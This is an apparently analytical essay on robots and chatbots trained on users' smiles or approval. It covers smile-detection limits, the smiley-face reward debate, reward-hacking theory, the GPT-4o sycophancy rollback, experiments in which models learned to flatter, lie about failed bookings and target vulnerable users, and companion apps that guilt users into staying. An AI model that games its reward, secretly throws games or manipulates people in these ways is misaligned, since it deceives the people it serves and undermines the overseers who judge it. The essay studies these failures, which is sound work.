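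Age can change what a smile means. Hoque and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children made more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded. The children who played snakes and ladders with Nao were 10 to 12 years old, and they smiled more in the games they won. A designer who applied the older children's results to a robot for preschoolers could wrongly assume that more smiling means more success. For babies and toddlers, Barrett and colleagues find that the evidence doesn't support the claim that they reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, or that they make it only for that emotion.

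They rate the evidence of reliability as weak at best for people blind from birth. Illness also matters, particularly for Cuayáhuitl's long-term aim of a robot for people with brain illnesses. Parkinson's disease, for example, can reduce facial movement, so a partner might enjoy a game without the camera detecting it.

### Newer software, same missing answer

Face-reading software has to detect how the face moves and then infer the feeling behind the movement. Detecting the movement is easier. Barrett and colleagues report that programs matched human experts' judgments of facial movements more than 90% of the time in well-lit, posed, frontal pictures. In a 2017 contest with everyday pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. A player leaning over a board with a hand on their chin is more like the everyday pictures than the posed ones.

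Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, are a newer option for both tasks. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested them on 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The experts agreed little with one another on most of the emotions. Whether the models did better or worse than this level of agreement depended on how the researcher extracted the ratings from their output. Even the higher result shows only that a model can match people's impressions, because the portraits did not show real people whose emotions could be detected.

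*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used 36 videos of object handovers between real people and a robot. Sixty observers described the emotions they saw. A vision-language model's descriptions were significantly closer to the observers' than the output of DeepFace, an older type of face-reading program. When the model could only name emotions, the two scored almost the same (0.808 and 0.799), and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the model's advantage therefore seems to come from its fuller descriptions.

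Those scores measure how closely the software agreed with onlookers, not how often it correctly read the feelings of the people in the videos. If onlookers mistake concentration for anger, software that agrees with them perfectly will too. Software used to train a game robot needs to be tested against what players report about the same moments.

### Enjoying it now, later and afterwards

Even if a robot could read a partner's feelings perfectly during a game, its designer would still have to choose which kind of happiness it should aim for. The designer may care about the partner's pleasure in the moment, how much they remember enjoying the game, whether they want to play again, or their wellbeing over months.

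Results can change even within an hour or so. Students did not prefer the version of Reeti that drew more laughter in the first session, and in the NASA simulation, which agent people trusted most depended on when the researchers asked. Neither study measured whether people wanted to return. A researcher could observe this by letting people leave and counting who starts another game, but that measure is also ambiguous, since someone who has just lost may want a rematch out of annoyance.

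A lasting benefit can differ from all of these. In Chen's trial, children enjoyed all three robots but learned the most from one. Cuayáhuitl hoped that games would slow cognitive decline, which a smile detector cannot measure.

Later outcomes are also harder to use as rewards. With Pepper's discount factor of 0.7, a rating that arrives 20 actions after a joke counts less than a thousandth as much as a smile immediately after it. Wellbeing takes months to change and has many causes besides the robot, so researchers would do better to measure it in a trial of the finished robot, with a comparison group, than to attribute changes in it to single remarks.

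### Why bias is worse than noise

More data can correct for random errors, but errors that depend on the robot's behaviour can make it learn the wrong thing. Suppose a robot can make either a friendly remark or a teasing one that makes people squirm. If their discomfort is measured as happiness, the robot could learn to tease.

| Invented figures | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Partners it pleases | 60% | 40% |
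| Pleased partners who smile | 70% | 70% |
| Other partners who smile | 20% | 50% |
| All partners who smile | 50% | 58% |

The last row follows from the others:

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.50 \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

Behavior B pleases fewer people but produces more smiles, because half of the people it doesn't please smile from embarrassment. A robot rewarded for smiles therefore settles on B. The camera counted only actual smiles, so the problem is not a detection error.

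Now suppose instead that the signal is noisy but unbiased between the behaviours, with 70% of pleased partners and 30% of the others smiling whatever the robot does. The smile rates become 54% for A and 46% for B. The gap is again eight points, this time in the right direction. What differs is the effect of collecting more data:

| Trials of each behaviour | Chance that A looks better, noisy signal | Chance that A looks better, biased signal |
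|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

With the biased signal, a robot that has seen little data still has some chance of picking A by luck. After 500 trials, that chance is almost zero.

B would produce more smiles than A even with a smaller bias than in the example. If the other figures stay the same, this happens once 37% of the partners B fails to please smile anyway. In the experiment with the broken form, about 90% of frustrated people smiled.

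### What helps, and how far

Additional signals help if they separate the smiles that mean pleasure from the ones that don't. Human judges recognised 84% of delighted smiles and 54% of frustrated ones. If they filtered the smiles in the invented example equally well, the robot would receive reward from 39% of partners with A and 37% with B. Even this mediocre filter would put A, the right behaviour, ahead, but a slightly worse one would not.

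Adding a second signal doesn't help if it has the same bias as the first. Embarrassment can cause both a smile and a rise in skin conductance, so rewarding both could favour B even more. What partners say is probably more useful, as it was for the robot waiter that learned from customers' replies.

Calibrating the program to each person corrects for differences in expressiveness. The program can record a partner's usual range during a few minutes of ordinary conversation and score later expressions against it, which would give the reserved partner and the expressive one equal influence on the choice of jokes. But calibration would not fix the invented example, because subtracting a partner's usual smile rate lowers the scores of A and B equally. To fix it, the program would have to learn what this person's smiles mean, and some people's smiles differ too little between emotional states for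 that. Of the eight students whose smiles Hoque and colleagues plot, three smiled with clearly different intensity when frustrated and when delighted, while one showed much the same pattern in both states.

Asking people gives the robot information that its camera can't. In the invented example, 25 honest answers about each behaviour would put A ahead more than 90% of the time, while thousands of smiles would favour B. If half of the displeased partners politely claimed to be pleased after either behaviour, A would still lead by 80% to 70%. Politeness would put B ahead only if displeased partners were sufficiently more likely to claim to be pleased after B, which could happen if the robot asks someone it has just embarrassed whether they liked it.

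*Multimodal measurements enhance insights into emotional responses to immediate feedback* gives one example of measuring arousal and feelings separately. The researchers tracked arousal by measuring students' skin conductance throughout a learning session, and after each piece of feedback they asked how the student felt, on a five-point scale of smiley faces. Asking that often would spoil a game, but a game robot could ask after a random sample of games, which would avoid hearing only from winners or from people who like giving opinions.

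Self-reports also have limits. Barrett and colleagues note that these reports depend on people's beliefs about themselves and that some people can't put their feelings into words. A preschool child may not understand a rating scale. In the crate-sorting experiment, volunteered answers were more informative than prompted ones, so a designer could keep a feedback button within reach throughout the game and have someone other than the robot ask an occasional question afterwards.

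## The theoretical case that rewarding displays of happiness goes wrong

An embarrassed smile can mislead a robot by accident. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, worry more about systems that get good at producing smiles. Their standard example is older than most of the robots that learned from faces.

### The tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building a love of humans into machines far more intelligent than people, because he thought fixed laws for robots would inevitably be ambiguous. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into more powerful machines as a reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. This is an affect reward for machines much more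 powerful than Pepper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the column as an example of technical failure in a book chapter on AI and global risk. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

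Hibbard replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled". In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

The charge of contradiction doesn't work against the 2001 design, because a system's skill at earning reward is separate from the rule that computes the reward, and Hibbard had proposed to fix that rule in advance. Cuayáhuitl's look-ahead method made Pepper much better at noughts and crosses without changing its reward table. A more intelligent machine would likewise get better at raising its smile score, whatever the detector counted as a smile.

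In a later email of the same thread, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile. His answer was about how it would "classify" them, though it is often shortened to "the machine knows the difference but doesn't care". A system can tell two images apart using only the images, but deciding which belongs in the category that earns reward depends on how it extends its training examples to new cases, and the examples don't settle that. *Magical Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, notes that there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, so any realistic training set leaves almost all of them unlabelled.

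This shows that the examples don't rule out a wrong classification, but not that a system would learn this particular one. Learning methods don't choose at random among all the rules that fit, and face-reading software handles most faces it has never seen. A point in Yudkowsky's first reply (2006) matters more for robots. While a system is weak, it can't make tiny smileys, so nobody ever corrects it for counting them as smiles. Something similar could happen on a small scale if designers tested a smile detector on reactions to Pepper's 18 scripted actions and then connected the robot to a language model, because the detector would then be scoring reactions to remarks that nobody had tested it on.

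Hibbard had by then revised his proposal so that the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like. In his last email of the exchange, Hibbard (2006) argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people about such categories would end up within the human consensus, and people clearly agree that a smiley is not a person. This answer is reasonable as long as people see the disputed cases and judge them freely. But Yudkowsky had already pointed out that a powerful system could manufacture the agreement too, with tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

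Better classification does not help with the other half of the objection either. *Magical Categories* supposes that the detector accepts exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A weak AI could then earn reward only by pleasing its programmers, but a strong one could wire their faces into permanent smiles. The detector would classify those smiles correctly, so the fault would lie in rewarding smiles.

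### The error Hibbard conceded

In a short 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard admits that the AI would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still rejects the claim that it would mistake smileys for people, and adds that his admission of the "true error" makes that claim moot.

The concession is broader than the smiley objection, because the note also applies to "long-term life satisfaction", which Hibbard was by then using instead of displays of happiness. Even if a machine measured satisfaction perfectly, it could be easier for it to change what satisfies people than to give them what they originally wanted.

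Yudkowsky had come close to this point nine years earlier. In an exchange quoted in Hibbard (2003), *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he objected that "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy a reward for happy faces and voices. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with drug addiction. It would no doubt learn this from people as they are now, but Hibbard overlooked that the machine might change people, after which a different connection could hold.

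*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) cited the column again. The wiki entry *Happiness maximizer* notes how people retreat from smiling faces as the goal to pleasure, then to happiness and then to "true happiness". Each new goal is more attractive than the last but harder for a machine to measure.

### Four routes to a high score

A robot that plays board games has at least four ways to raise its affect reward without making its partner happier in the sense its designers meant, even though it can't physically alter its partner's face.

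| Route | What a game robot might do | What it takes to learn this |
|---|---|---|
| Affecting the sensor | Tilts its head to the angle at which the software scores faces highest | Trial and error |
| Provoking the expression without the feeling | Says "Smile, I'm taking a photo!" after every move | Trial and error |
| Changing the person | Praises every move | Trial and error |
| | Is curt for a week so that ordinary politeness comes as a relief | Credit for delayed rewards |
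| Steering towards people who are easily pleased | Greets whichever group is already laughing | Trial and error |
| | Ends games early with solemn players | Credit for delayed rewards |

The head-tilting robot doesn't need to understand cameras, because training strengthens the tilt if the score rises whenever it tilts its head. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real case in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead exploited the learned reward by placing itself between the object and the camera. The photo trick is just as easy to learn, even for a bandit algorithm with no state, because people tend to smile on request and the reward arrives within seconds.

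Praise is a less clear-cut failure because it probably does please people at first. It becomes a failure if partners come to rely on it or stop believing it. A robot that offers a hint whenever its partner looks stuck can fail in a similar way. Each hint brings a relieved smile, so the robot gives more hints, and after a month the partner can't finish a game alone. The robot can create this dependence without being trained to, because it is rewarded for each hint separately.

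Lowering a partner's expectations is different because it reduces the robot's reward before raising it. Suppose that ordinary play earns 0.3 of affect per game. If the robot is curt for five games and earns −0.2 in each, it gives up 2.5 points in all. If plain politeness then earns 0.5, a gain of 0.2 per game, the robot recovers the loss after 13 more games. A robot trained on single games can't learn this, because its training never connects coldness in one game with smiles in later ones. A robot trained on months of play with the same partner could learn it without forming a plan. The update rule that credits earlier moves for a later win would also credit the curt games for later smiles.

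If designers try several versions of the robot and keep the one that gets the most smiles over a month, they accidentally select for slow effects on people, even though each version learned only from immediate smiles.

In his original column, Hibbard warned of an extreme form of the fourth route, in which maximising average human happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. In a university atrium the effect would be milder. Like the UNO robot rewarded for its players' mean mood, a robot rewarded for its average smile score would gain by avoiding visitors who rarely smile. These could include people with Parkinson's disease, who are among the partners Cuayáhuitl had in mind.

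### How good a proxy has to be

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce perverse results. Skalse and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Goodhart on monetary management in Britain. As a law it is vague about when things go wrong, so they replace it with a definition. Let $J_S(\pi)$ be the smiles that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $J_H(\pi)$ the happiness it produces. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

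$$J_S(\pi) > J_S(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_H(\pi) < J_H(\pi')$$

In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ brings more smiles and less happiness. This condition is very easy to meet. Take three robots that smiles and happiness rank in the same order, and add a fourth that decides at random before each game whether to be friendly or rude:

| Robot | Smiles | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 1 |
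| Joking | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Rude | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly in 60% of games, rude in the rest | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The joking robot gets more smiles than the fourth robot but makes people less happy, so this pair of rewards is hackable. The same argument works whenever a policy's relative position differs between the two scales. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible doesn't avoid the problem.

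Few useful proxies could pass that test, but failing it isn't always alarming. In the example, a robot trained on smiles would become the friendly one, which is best on both measures. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They cite Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five. In some such experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy at first and then collapsed, so a pilot study halfway through training would have missed the problem.

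The theoretical results are more favourable for robots with a short list of behaviours. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful proxy is unhackable for any finite set of at least two policies that differ in what they do. They don't show that smiles are such a proxy, and smiles can fail even when the robot has only two behaviours, as in the example of the teasing remark that made people squirm.

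Their cleaning-robot example suggests when a simplified reward is safe. If three rooms matter equally, designers can safely reward the robot for cleaning just two of them. But if they reward it only for the attic, it will rank a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, designers can leave things out of the reward as long as their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing they include. A smile reward leaves out honesty, learning and a fair contest, which together surely matter more to most partners than one extra smile.

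*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical standard for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy that people already use and calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, average speed was the proxy for good traffic flow. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left everyone behind them waiting indefinitely. By this standard, a robot rewarded for people's smiles has hacked its reward if people enjoy its company less than they enjoyed the company of the scripted robot it replaced.

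### Rewards that the robot can influence

All these definitions assume that the partner's true preferences stay put. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption. Their model adds a variable $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. An affect reward that reads the partner's face at every moment corresponds to what they call the real-time objective:

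$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The problem comes from the subscript $\theta_t$, which means that each moment is scored by the person as they are at that moment. The system can therefore do well by changing the person into someone who gives high scores. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into someone who likes them, and each later showing scores 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him.

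Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of simple cases. If a one-way change in the person raises the average reward the system can earn from then on, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon, however much reward the system loses at first. The curt robot was an example, with a horizon of 18 games.

A short horizon removes that incentive but leaves others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes trust later, so only a system that optimizes one step ahead would use it. Flattery may work the same way. If partners tire of it within a few games, a robot that learns from months of games will flatter less than one that learns from the next smile. Changing the horizon therefore replaces one kind of influence with another.

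The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a child cries whenever he loses, and a patient robot teaches him over several unpleasant games to take defeat well, after which he smiles more. The numbers follow the same pattern as for the robot that was curt for a week, because in both cases affect falls at first, the person changes, and scores are higher from then on. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, and note that the influence can seem desirable when a different story is told about the same numbers. Someone has to decide which changes in a partner are welcome before a formula can reward them.

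They compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences, for instance, would keep giving the crying child easy wins. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In several of their examples, no policy meets that condition, so the system can only do nothing.

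### Proposed remedies

One family of proposals treats the reward as evidence of what people want, which must be interpreted before it is optimised. In the example of the friendly and the teasing remark, a program given the rates at which displeased people smile after each could calculate that a smile means pleasure 84% of the time after the friendly remark and 48% after the teasing one, and would then choose correctly. But those rates are hard to get. If partners smile after 58% of teasing remarks, it could be that 40% are pleased and half of the others smile anyway, or equally that 80% are pleased and a tenth of the others smile. Smiles alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the program needs another source of evidence, such as people's answers.

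*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a proxy reward with human feedback and proves that the corrected reward is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But that definition compares policies by a fixed true reward, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that changes what its partner wants.

Staying close to a trusted policy is the remedy with the most theory behind it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward when a policy moves away from the base:

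$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the improvement in a reward over the base policy, each $\sigma$ is the typical spread of that reward under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the base in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. If the bracket is positive, the true reward has certainly risen.

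The guarantee is weak for a smile reward. Suppose the trusted robot picks equally among ten remarks, while the new one picks one remark 20% of the time and the others equally often. Then $\chi^2$ is 0.11, and smiles can rise by at most 0.33 of their spread. If the remarks' smile scores correlate with happiness at 0.3, the formula guarantees a gain in happiness only when smiles rise by more than 0.32 of their spread, which hardly any set of remarks would achieve. At a correlation of 0.7, a rise of 0.24 is enough. The remedy therefore works best for signals that were already good, such as smiles averaged over many partners.

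The method did better than its guarantee when Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in five simulated environments. In one, a program controlled insulin for patients with diabetes, and its proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin. The true score, in thousands, was −72.6 for the base policy, −599 after unrestrained training on the proxy and −47.6 when training penalised departure from the base policy, measured by $\chi^2$. Penalising only differences in individual actions didn't improve on the base policy here, because slightly less insulin at each step adds up to dangerous glucose levels. If a robot praises its partner slightly more often than the trusted version does, the effects could add up in the same way. The guarantee also conflicts with Cuayáhuitl's wish for more variety, because it doesn't cover anything that the trusted policy never does.

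A cruder remedy is to cap the affect term. If affect can add or subtract at most $C$ points per game, pleasing the partner can never be worth more than $2C$. On Pepper's scale, the robot loses 10 points by deliberately losing and 4 by deliberately drawing, so ignoring discounts, a cap below 5 rules out deliberate losses and a cap below 2 also rules out deliberate draws. A cap also stops the robot from chatting indefinitely with a cheerful partner. But it doesn't control how the robot reaches the cap, and saying "Smile, I'm taking a photo!" will usually reach it faster than playing a good game.

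Designers can also forbid some behaviours. Hibbard imagined a super-intelligent lawyer searching such rules for loopholes, and Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints only move the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints. This seems too pessimistic for a robot with scripted remarks, since an engineer can delete the flattering ones. Rules are harder to write when a language model composes the remarks. A ban on false statements would let through "I'll be so lonely if you stop now", which may not count as a statement of fact. A ban on hidden influence would also miss it, because the remark is a guilt trip, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses as its example of manipulation that happens in the open.

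Asking people afterwards corrects for embarrassed smiles and staged photographs. As a reward, however, it shares a weakness that Carroll and colleagues find in their "final reward" objective, under which the person as they are at the end judges everything that came before. This gives the system a strong incentive to change the person first, and Carroll and colleagues describe the objective as carte blanche for influence. In Bob's case, converting him is the best policy even over a single step.

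Questionnaire answers are safer when they are used only to evaluate the robot and not to train it, because the robot then gains nothing by flattering people into good answers. This protection weakens each time designers revise the robot to improve its questionnaire results, because they are then partly selecting for those results.

### Whether secretly losing is deception

Rules about speech don't cover losing on purpose, the behaviour that Cuayáhuitl's question about winning suggests. A weak move isn't a statement, so a robot that throws a game has not told a lie. But people playing a competitive game normally assume that their opponent is trying, so a deliberate loss leaves them with a false belief about why they won. If the robot then says "You were too good for me", it is also lying.

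*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes judging such cases by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Secret losing is covert, and a heavily weighted affect reward supplies the incentive. Intent is less clear. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* defines a system as intending a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A program that looks ahead, finds the losing moves and plays one would meet this definition. A policy that learned to play weak openings because smiles tended to follow them probably wouldn't, although it misleads the partner just as much. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) addresses this by attributing intent to a system from its designers' intentions or from its foreseeable effects. Under this approach, throwing games would count as intended if the designers saw in the logs that the robot had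 started doing it and left it running.

The harm depends on what the partner does with the result. A parent who secretly lets a small child win also deceives the child, but few people mind, because nothing depends on who wins. More might depend on it for Cuayáhuitl's intended partners. Someone with a brain illness, or their family, could take a month of wins at noughts and crosses as a sign that the illness isn't getting worse.

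So secretly losing is deception whenever the partner believes the game is a real contest, and how wrong it is depends on the stakes. A partner who has agreed to play a robot that adjusts to their level isn't deceived, even if the robot never mentions which moves it held back on. Getting that agreement would take one sentence before the first game. Knowing about the adjustment might make winning less enjoyable, and a designer could test this by telling half of the players and comparing how much each half enjoys the game. If the players who know enjoy it much less, then much of the robot's reward had been coming from players' false belief that they were winning a real contest.

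## Failures in deployed systems trained on user approval, and the legal limits

No one has studied a large fleet of robots that learned from their partners' feelings. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots, which may learn from signs of approval such as thumbs-up clicks, though they usually can't see a smile. Millions of people use them, so problems that a small trial would miss may appear.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

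In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing human approval, for example by exploiting people's quirks instead of improving the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

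OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

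A weighted sum can easily behave like this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on each of two new signals the honest answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Invented figures | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Primary signal 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 |

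The honest answer still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, so a team that tested them separately would approve both, even though training with both favours flattery.

The example shows how OpenAI's explanation could be right but doesn't confirm it. The company calls the explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

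Before launch, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it despite the testers' concerns. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. By then the flattery was a big news story, and Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

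OpenAI proposed two kinds of fix. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could replace flattery with slower kinds of influence, as with the robot that was curt for a week. In its later account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. The second fix seems better because it doesn't depend on user approval.

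A robot's designers could easily make the same mistake. If they reward smiles or ratings and then ask a few players whether they like the robot, they are using approval both to train it and to test it. OpenAI's mistake was discovered quickly because a huge number of people used the same model and many could compare their experiences in public, but a flattering robot in 20 homes might go unnoticed for months.

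### Manipulating the few who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to run a controlled experiment, which the ChatGPT episode was not. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The simulated users talked with the model and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers then used a method called KTO to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. They repeated this cycle until users' satisfaction stopped rising.

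They used four kinds of conversation, each only one or two exchanges long:

- In a therapy-like chat, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful got advice that left out the risks.
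- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, but every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest had backgrounds suggesting independence, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

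Small trials could easily miss this problem. If 2% of partners are vulnerable in this way, a trial with 20 players has a 33% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 players, and most of the robot trials in classrooms and laboratories had far fewer. Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the problem either, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original.

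The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues added safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this had little effect on the therapy model's behaviour. The examples improved its scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

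These results depend on how the researchers wrote the simulated users. They acknowledge that some of the feedback is unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real people would have to behave that way for the problem to arise. That is plausible, but the experiment included no real users. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer horizons increase the harm.

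A robot can target vulnerable partners only if it can tell its partners apart. Neither Pepper's policy nor Nao's bandit could do that, but Tega kept a separate policy for each child. A robot designed this way wouldn't need to recognise vulnerability, because each policy would drift towards whatever its own partner rewarded. A robot that used a language model and remembered earlier conversations could adapt to each partner in the same way, using sentences nobody had checked.

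The booking task also resembles secretly losing a game on purpose. In both, the partner sees a pleasing result but can't see how the machine produced it.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer artificial friends, partners or confidants, so they are closer to social robots than general assistants are. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four pairs of messages. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

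| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37% over the first five apps and 31% with Flourish included, though the paper's abstract gives 37% for all 1,200 goodbyes. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleas not to abandon the chatbot and descriptions of it physically holding the user back.

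The audit doesn't show that training on approval caused any of this. Most of these apps earn money from advertising or paid extras, so they gain when people stay, but the researchers did not see how the companies trained their models. Some of the apps also offer characters created by users, and possessiveness may be part of a character's role. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave, though its motives are not the only way it differs from the other apps.

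De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments. In one, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that included one of these replies, with the neutral reply reworded, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

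| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint raised curiosity after a long chat from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale. Expected enjoyment of continuing was 57 with the hint and 58 without it, so people didn't stay because they were having fun. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated, often politely, that they wanted to leave.

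These results suggest that a reward for time or messages would favour the hint, as would the mall robot's reward for a second turn. The effect is so large that a bandit like the mall robot's could find it within a few dozen goodbyes. A reward based on enjoyment would give the robot little reason to use or avoid the hint. Asking whether the reply felt manipulative would work better, because people rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, even the hint, which didn't make them want to quit.

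A robot can do this without a language model. Pepper, for example, could be scripted to say, "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you." The experiments can't show how people would react to the same words from a robot standing in front of them, or after hearing those words every evening for a month.

### Comfort and dependence

Companions also do some good. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of its datasets, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They also report that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. The two findings are compatible because people can miss a companion that comforted them.

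There is much less evidence on physical robots. The trials with Tega and Nao measured smiles, attention and vocabulary, not whether children came to depend on the robot. The closest evidence of dependence is that children looked at Nao for longer in the last session, which could reflect attachment or just curiosity about a robot they wouldn't see again. Researchers could test for dependence by recording how often children ask for the robot between sessions and whether they spend less time with their friends.

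### Who noticed, and what fixed it

| | ChatGPT update | Models trained on simulated users | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval rewarded** | Real users' clicks, among other signals | Simulated users' clicks | Unknown, but most apps gain when people stay |
| **Period** | Single replies | One or two exchanges | Unknown |
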